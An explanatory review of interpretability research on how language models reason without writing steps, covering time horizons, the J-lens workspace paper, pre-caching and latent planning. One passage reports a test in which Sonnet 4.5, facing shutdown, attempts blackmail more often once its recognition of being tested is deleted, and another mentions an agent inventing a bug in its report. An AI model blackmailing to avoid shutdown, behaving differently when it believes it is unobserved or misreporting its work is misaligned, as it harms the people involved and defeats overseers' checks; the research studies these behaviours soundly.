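Here $h$ is the horizon, since $P(h) = 1/2$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The method comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and uses the method for models that are allowed to reason in writing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied it to models solving competition mathematics problems without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, and Greenblatt considered its estimates roughly reasonable. In the version on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt reports that the horizon doubles about every nine months and warns that horizons may differ on other kinds of task.

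Subramani ran his test because early reports put Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, compared with two or three for earlier models. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 post, the UK's AI Security Institute based its 30-minute estimate only on mathematics. The post used a wider set of 37 benchmarks, and its best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. *Think Fast*, an earlier paper based on the same benchmarks, predicted that models would not reach 30 minutes until around the end of the decade.

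The estimate depends heavily on assumed scores for hypothetical tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks but did poorly on some with short tasks, such as 15% on KenKen number puzzles. The fitted curve for the short-answer tasks is therefore nearly flat, with $\beta = 0.276$. On this curve, success falls from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of two and a half hours, and the confidence interval for the horizon runs from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. To constrain the curve, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the horizon to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra scored near the maximum, without adding imaginary ones, gave a horizon of 9 minutes.

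One commenter objected that Astra might well solve more than half of new tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the data show only that its horizon is longer than about 8 minutes. The objection is sound, because the upper end of the range comes largely from the assumed zeros. The figure for GPT-5.5, 3.0 minutes, is also uncertain, with an interval from under a minute to 62 minutes.

Comparing scores on the same benchmarks avoids the curve. Astra did as well as GPT-5.5 or better on 33 of the 37, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. The gains were uneven:

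| Benchmark, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups with up to ten hops | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

A time horizon in minutes also can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps. Subramani estimates that someone who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the factual questions Astra sometimes misses. Yet these questions require many lookups in strict order, while a long mathematics problem may contain parts that a model can compute in parallel or recognise from training.

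When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt for each mathematics problem, Astra's accuracy rose by 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model at least 500 extra columns in which to compute.

### Leaked questions, shortcuts and hidden reasoning

Astra's scores could be misleading if the test questions were in its training data. Subramani initially suspected that this explained the mathematics results. It can't easily explain Astra's scores on his own questions, because he made them up for the test. He also left the answers out of the forum post so that future models wouldn't train on them. Questions from published benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond could still have been in the training data.

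Shortcuts are harder to exclude, and Subramani accepts that Astra may skip some steps. It might go directly from the Danube to the airport, for instance. But all four versions of the element question have the same answer and ending, so if Astra were guessing from the ending, its accuracy should be about the same on each. Instead, it fell from 100% to 20% as the chain grew.

Astra does not appear to have reasoned in text hidden from users. OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer in Subramani's test and for all 71,000 samples in the benchmark researchers' experiment with added numbers. Outsiders have to trust these counts because they come from OpenAI. Astra's mistakes also suggest that it had no hidden reasoning, because a model that wrote out its steps should rarely fail on questions this simple.

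The remaining explanation is that Astra does more in its activations. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, though OpenAI says it limited the looping. Subramani suggests that even a little looping could help a lot, because the early layers run again after the model has found the bridge entity and can then retrieve a fact they missed the first time. Researchers gave the older models the same second pass manually, through back-patching.

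## Which part of the state carries unspoken reasoning?

If GPT-6 Astra makes four hops without writing anything, each intermediate answer has to exist somewhere in its hidden states. But the same vectors also encode grammar, tone, line length and much else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that unspoken reasoning mainly uses a small part of the state, built from directions that each correspond to a word the model could say. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5.

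### The J-lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words a model becomes more likely to write, now or later, if a hidden state changes slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix of such sensitivities. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Each entry of the matrix in brackets gives the change in one number of the final state at position $t'$ per tiny change in one number of the layer-$\ell$ state at position $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over both positions and over a thousand prompts. The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it:

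$$\text{J-lens: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix up the concept a direction encodes with how that concept is used in the prompt. Suppose a direction encodes Portugal, and a small push along it raises the score of "Portugal" by 2 in each of four contexts. In each context, the push also raises one other word by 4: "Portuguese" in a text about languages, "euro" in one about money, "Lisbon" in one about capitals and "Europe" in one about continents. "Portugal" comes second in every context, but it comes first when the scores are averaged over all four, because it gains 2 and each of the other words gains 1.

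Each word's row of $W_U J_\ell$ is its J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that averaging is linear, so this vector is still the direction in which a small push raises the word's score fastest on average. A large push may have a different effect because the real layers aren't linear.

The tuned lens often shows the final answer too early. On a question with "Mars" as the hidden step and "red" as the answer, it showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On six kinds of prompt with a known hidden step, the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than either older lens, though on two-hop questions it was only modestly better than the logit lens.

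### From word directions to the J-space

The vocabulary has more words than the state has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can produce practically any state. To pick out a part of the state, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many vectors a sum may use. The J-space is the set of states that can be produced by adding at most $k$ J-lens vectors in nonnegative amounts, where $k$ is usually 25 or less. In the earlier two-dimensional example with directions $a$, $b$ and $c$, $k = 1$ would allow only the points on three rays from the origin, while $k = 2$ would allow the whole plane.

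The J-space component of a real state is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is everything else. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors are typically more active than chance. They account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether a model reasons with these directions, the researchers exchanged two of them. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the vectors for "spider" and "ant":

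$$V = [v_s\ \ v_t], \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ computes how much of each vector the state contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of the state doesn't change.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fits the new entity became the model's first choice in 54% of cases on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

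The "spider" vector might contain some "8" and the "ant" vector some "6", in which case swapping them would have inserted the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the two swaps at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer from the animal.

Swaps also worked on other kinds of hidden steps. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered "big" in Chinese, while the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long". The model was also asked to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," and the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. That line normally ended in "coming fight". When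 the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

### What the rest of the state contributes

These swaps show that the model uses J-lens vectors, but another direction for "spider" might work just as well. For a fairer comparison, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each bridge entity without the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged the states from prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the entities. They split each probe into a J-space part, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

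| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row shows where most of the 28% comes from. Changing the remainder can cause later layers to write the new entity into the J-space, and when the researchers blocked this, the effect almost disappeared. They held fixed only the words for the bridge entity, so they didn't directly block the new answer.

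Spoken reports depended on the J-space even more. Researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping in the J-space part of a different item's concept put that item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the rest of the concept did so in 5%, even though the rest held about 93% of the variance.

### Three steps of arithmetic

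An arithmetic problem can show whether hidden steps happen in sequence. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The intermediate value 21 reached the top of the J-lens at about 71% depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers also changed each value at one layer at a time, using the difference between average states from prompts with different intermediate values. Changing 21 flipped the answer at around 71% depth, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens therefore showed each number at about the depth where the model was using it.

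On Sonnet 4.5, they swapped individual concepts in the same calculation.

| Swap | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |
| 17 or 4 for another number | Almost no effect | The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space |

The swaps in the first two rows insert the same number, 63, but lead to different answers because different steps remain. If the swaps had only pushed the model toward writing a certain number, both answers should have been the same. The last row shows that the J-space doesn't contain the whole calculation. When the researchers traced how each part of the state influenced the output, most of the influence passed through the remainder.

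Sonnet 4.5 can also do arithmetic while writing about something else. It was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and it wrote only the sentence. Midway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

### One vector, many questions

If a model stores intermediate results in the J-space for further use, one stored concept should serve many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changed the answers about capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

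The full results are more mixed. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the predicted answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked by far the most often for countries, the example in Anthropic's summary, with 42 successes in 48 trials. It never worked for number words at normal strength.

Swaps mostly failed where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. To explain the results for number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may either compute with small integers outside the J-space or encode them inside it in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors. The arithmetic results are consistent with either explanation, since swapping 4 or 17 did nothing while swapping 21 or 42 worked. Numbers the model has computed may be easier to find with J-lens vectors than small numbers it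 has just read.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A model can use a fact through the J-space for one task and without it for another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language almost every time but left the continuations largely unaffected.

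The researchers made this swap only at the question's tokens, so the passage's columns still encoded Spanish. A continuation can draw on those columns directly, which may be enough to explain why it stayed in Spanish. A second test, on the character count that Claude models use for line breaks, avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a fixed-width text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

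Gurnee and colleagues conclude that "automatic" tasks bypass the J-space, while reports and flexible reasoning depend on it. But they can't yet predict which tasks will count as automatic, and they suggest that independence from the J-space could define the term. That definition would make the conclusion true by construction, so testing it requires an independent measure of automaticity, such as how often a task occurs in training.

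### Deleting the J-space

The researchers also removed most of the J-space's contents at once by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the vector for any word among the ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, so that the deletion wouldn't simply block the model's next word. Deleting vectors over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to near zero.

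Over fourteen tasks, the damage was very uneven:

| Little or no effect | Below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) |
| Classifying sentiment | Analogies and cipher decoding |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and summaries |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

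This split doesn't cleanly separate reasoning tasks from the rest, because many trivia questions need only one fact. In every task on the left, the model chooses from given options or finds the answer in the text, while on the right it has to produce the answer itself. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the form of the answer rather than the amount of reasoning.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, allows a closer comparison because the model can solve the same problems with or without written steps. The deletion reduced its accuracy far less when it wrote out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

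Their procedure partly favours this interpretation because the deletion spares the model's most likely next tokens. Just before a model writes the 21 in "4 + 17 = 21", 21 is probably one of those tokens, so it is kept. When the model answers at once, 21 is an intermediate value that it isn't about to write, so the deletion can remove it. Part of the benefit of writing out the solution may therefore come from this exemption. Writing also breaks the problem into easier steps and gives the model a chance to correct mistakes.

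The exemption usually ends once the model has written 21 and moved on. The model can still do well after that, which is some evidence that it reads the number from the text it has written. A more direct test would leave the J-space alone until the model had written 21, then delete only 21 from it. If the model still reached 49, the written number would have replaced the internal one.

### Deleting a suspicion, and training reflections

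A narrower deletion changed what a model did. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers deleted 28 such word directions, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

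This is better evidence that a model acts on its recognition of a test than the small steering effects found in open models. But the comparison runs had no deletion, so general disruption could have contributed to the effect. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone.

The researchers also tested whether teaching a model what to say when interrupted changes what it does when nobody interrupts, as it should if the model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. They took unfinished transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on ethical answers to that question. They then placed it in transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after.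 Deleting 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. In a second test, on role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, the deletion undid only part of the improvement.

### Layers and capacity

The J-space seems to carry unspoken reasoning only between about 38% and 92% of a model's depth. In earlier layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the next token. The early noise could be a failure of the lens, so the researchers looked for the lower boundary without it. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

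The figure of 25 active vectors overstates how many separate ideas fit. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any one comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it was apparently representing the category through its members. When the list turned to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

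A calculation also competes with other contents of the model's activations. When the researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When they replaced the farm animals with a sum, a fruit and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer appeared strongly somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task. Several lines of unspoken reasoning may therefore interfere with one another, even if each is short.

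### A global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar functional role, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

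The model's weights give some support to the comparison with a shared workspace. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads specialise in copying J-space contents to later positions. When the researchers disabled 1% of the heads in these layers, chosen because they do this copying, the model's success rate at reporting a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled randomly chosen heads.

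Anthropic invited outside comments, published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They also thought 25 concepts were too many, since human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four. The experiments with mixed countries and word lists partly address these objections, although Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

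Dehaene and Naccache see the lack of recurrence as a key difference between transformers and the brain. In the brain, signals circulate and can sustain a thought, while a transformer's forward pass runs through the layers once. They suggest two partial substitutes for recurrence. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and each written token starts another pass.

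In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that research on model internals has produced. They are still unsure about parts of the case for a workspace, and very unsure whether the models have experiences. The swaps are good evidence of where unspoken reasoning happens, whether or not the comparison with the brain holds.

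### What a list of words leaves out

Each J-lens vector corresponds to one token, but many concepts need several. On a question whose hidden step was "photosynthesis", the J-lens could show at most "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens", which averages the states just before a given word would naturally appear and compares them with the states before other words. It recovered the whole word. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven also changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

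A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other, so the J-lens can't replace the work on binding. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists, and don't know whether these are noise or contents they fail to recognise. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

### Tests on open models

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of Anthropic's models, so independent checks have to use open ones. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It accepts that models have a "cognitive space" that holds intermediate results during a forward pass, and that the J-lens is a useful but limited way to read it. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, also includes a replication on an open model in his invited commentary. The two replications may be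 the same work, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

Neuronpedia's interactive *Jacobian lens* shows "spiders" at the top of the J-space when a Qwen model answers the question about legs. Such readings don't test whether the model uses the word. The tool's developers have added lenses for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* did not reproduce the results that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude models. GPT-2 is far smaller, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a J-space that works in the same way. The failure therefore doesn't contradict their results, but it is a reason not to assume that every transformer reasons as Claude does.

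## Does the state prepare for words that come later?

Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote a line ending in "coming fight", its hidden states encoded "fight". Researchers have found later words in the hidden states of other models too, even though training scores each prediction only on the next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. In the breadcrumbs account, the model computes only what helps predict the next word, and this happens to be useful for later words as well.

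In the Lisbon chat, encoding Portugal in the activations at "Lisbon" could be a breadcrumb. It helps if the next words are ", Portugal", and it also makes "Portuguese" easier to predict two sentences later. Working out which words rhyme with the end of a line of verse would be pre-caching, because the next token is a line break whatever the rhyme.

### How training rewards preparation

Training adds up the losses at all positions in a text, where the loss at a position is low if the model gave the actual next token a high probability. The gradient measures how the total responds to a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The same weights $\theta$ do the work at every position. If $\theta_i$ stands for their use at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the gradient is

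$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big)$$

The first term trains the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction made there. The terms with $j > i$ exist because attention at position $j$ reads from position $i$. These terms can train the model to pre-cache, because they let a bad prediction at the end of a line change what the model learns to compute at the beginning.

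Wu and colleagues devised myopic training, which removes those terms. A myopic model still uses activations from earlier positions, but training treats them as fixed, so the model doesn't learn to prepare information at one position for use at a later one. If the myopic model has a higher loss than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. Two-layer transformers read a series of random numbers. At random positions they had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and elsewhere they only had to repeat the current number. The sum is easy if every position has already computed its own sine, and hard if one layer has to compute ten sines at once. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for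 always answering zero. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when only 1% of positions required the sum and about 90% of the sines were never needed.

The result on ordinary text was very different. With the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, the loss was 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not read from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model only to predict the next token, while letting it read the ordinary model's earlier states. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the next word by preparing for later ones.

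In the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. Wu and colleagues concluded that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. But they retrained existing Pythia models instead of training new ones from scratch, so part of the trend may reflect how much pre-caching each model had to unlearn. The texts were 64 tokens long, too short for long-range preparation, and the largest model is small by today's standards.

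Arithmetic depends on pre-caching more than ordinary text does. The ordinary GPT-2 was right 96% of the time when trained to multiply a seven-digit number by a four-digit one, and the myopic one was right 60% of the time. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model and hurt the myopic one. The zeros are trivial to predict, so only the losses at later positions train a model to compute anything useful at the zeros' positions. GPT-6 Astra's gain from 500 irrelevant numbers may depend on the same training signal.

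### Future words in Gemma 2

A model applies the same weights at every position, so it can also compute a feature at positions where that feature isn't useful. For example, weights that learn to track an open quotation mark because this helps near the end of a quotation will track it at every other position too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They separate its effect on training from the effects of pre-caching and direct learning for the next token.

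Tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap more than six times the one in GPT-2. Model size therefore can't be the only thing that determines how much pre-caching helps, though the texts and training also differed. Probes read grammatical features about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching.

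Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B they used an intervention on the finished model. They deleted one sparse-autoencoder feature at position $i$ and measured $d_j$, the change in the model's predicted probabilities for token $j$:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If deleting a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and all later predictions by a total of 0.6, $Q$ is 3. A high $Q$ suggests that the feature mainly serves later tokens. The researchers then trained a linear map to use a single hidden state to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features the map relied on. The map relied less on features with a high $Q$ than on those that directly helped with the next token.

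Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It does show that being able to read a future word from a state is poor evidence of pre-caching, but Gemma could still be preparing for later tokens, because a feature can help predict them without identifying any of them. Many of the features with extreme values of $Q$ responded to code or to the formal structure of a text. Tracking an open bracket, for instance, helps a model write valid code but gives little information about which word comes three tokens later.

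### How far ahead, and along how many paths?

How much the state encodes about later tokens depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed the hidden states of the whole prompt into one code and the final state behind each generated token into another, then measured the mutual information between the two codes.

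In the grammar task, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path task, the prompt lists a graph's edges in random order, and the model writes a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the information did not fall steadily. When the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's states carried more information about the second node than about the first. The model may work backwards from the goal, as the small tree-climbing transformer does. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also point out that the edges leave less uncertainty about the last step, which could produce the same pattern.

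Every graph had two correct paths and one false one, which shared no nodes along the way. On short paths that the model solved, its states on the prompt carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't write as about the false one. On longer paths, where accuracy was 60% instead of 92%, the ratio was 1.45. The model seems to find both correct paths before it starts writing one, at least on easy graphs. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made no interventions, so they can't tell whether the model uses the information about the path it doesn't write.

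### Reading the whole answer in advance

Researchers have used probes to look for properties of an entire reply before the model writes its first word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of the prompt to predict the reply's length, the number of reasoning steps, the choice of character in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. Other probes predicted how confident the answer would be and whether it would be factually consistent. The researchers conclude that models plan their responses.

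However, the prompt often determines these properties. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) points out that when a model has to say whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of some item, the length of its written reasoning is usually proportional to the length of the sequence. A probe that predicts the length of the reasoning may therefore only be detecting the length of the sequence. Similarly, a probe that predicts a wrong answer may be detecting a hard question. Such a probe could still be useful, for example to warn a user, but it can work even if the model hasn't planned any of its reply.

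### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to treating a successful probe as evidence of planning. A model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has very predictable future tokens and no need to plan. They propose two conditions, both of which require interventions:

1. Forward planning: a representation in the current state causes the model to write a particular word or concept later, beyond the next token.
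2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the state above "Texas" may already encode "Austin", and deleting that information may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model can write "is" without encoding "Austin".

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

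Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An attribution graph showed features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

The researchers then suppressed both features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed too. After a first line about moonlight, the model ended its second with "the meadow's verdant green" instead of "the peaceful night". "Verdant" leads up to "green", so the experiment meets both conditions, as does the later swap of "fight" for "light" in Sonnet 4.5.

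Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey's team didn't report how strongly they steered the model. Adding a feature may show only what the model can do, but the suppression test removed a feature the model had produced itself.

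### Smaller models look the rhyme up late

Open models show simpler planning, mostly in the larger sizes. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" follows. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was correct, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Deleting the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five often corrected wrong answers, even in the 4B and 8B models. These results meet both conditions, but the plan extends only one word past the next.

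Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line toward a different sound, the 14B model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for its ordinary rhymes. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When given the steered line without its last word, the model was no more likely to find the new rhyme than when given the original line. In most couplets, attention retrieved the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second. In a few, the model seemed to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

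Models of around 2 billion parameters show even less sign of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for the carrot couplet, and that features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last token. The paper calls this improvisation.

Jacopin tested the line break directly in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's original rhyme. The feature may have been the wrong one, so Jacopin also replaced the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared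 with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance.

The patch didn't change the activations at the original rhyme word, so the model could still retrieve the rhyme from there, as Qwen3 does. CodeLlama likewise seems to work out a box's contents only when asked. Jacopin doesn't treat the result as refuting the Claude study, and suggests that planning at the line break may appear only in larger models.

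| Result | Does the state cause the later word? | Does it shape the words before it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in 70% of cases | Yes |
| "A" or "an" in Qwen3 14B | Yes | Yes, by one word |
| Rhymes in Qwen3 14B | Yes, about 40% of the time | Little evidence |
| Rhymes in Gemma 2 2B | No effect found at the line break | No effect found |
| Paths and properties of whole replies | Unknown without interventions | Unknown without interventions |

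### Before a model writes several steps

The longest plan that meets both conditions covers one line of verse. None of these experiments found a state that encodes a series of reasoning steps and makes the model write toward the last one. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probes on chains of thought ranked the correct token in their top five more than half the time only for the next two positions. They predicted further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Researchers can sometimes read the final answer from the activations part-way through a chain, but the answer can be encoded without influencing the steps that lead up to it.

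A model therefore doesn't need a complete plan to begin a chain of thought. It can write a plausible first step and then work out the second. Its state may already contain rough information about the answer or the length of the solution, but the model probably computes the details of later steps as it writes.

Current reasoning models may plan further than the models in these studies. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text always supplies the correct next word. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" still continues from the correct "an". In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model has to continue from its mistakes, so a bad early step can lose it the reward for the whole solution.

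## Why does writing out steps let a model compute more?

A model can benefit from writing a chain of thought even if it hasn't planned it, because each token it writes starts another forward pass. A model that answers immediately has to do all its work on the question in a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Writing an intermediate result first lets the next pass start at the bottom layer with that result as input. In a standard transformer, this is the only way a result from a high layer can reach the lower layers.

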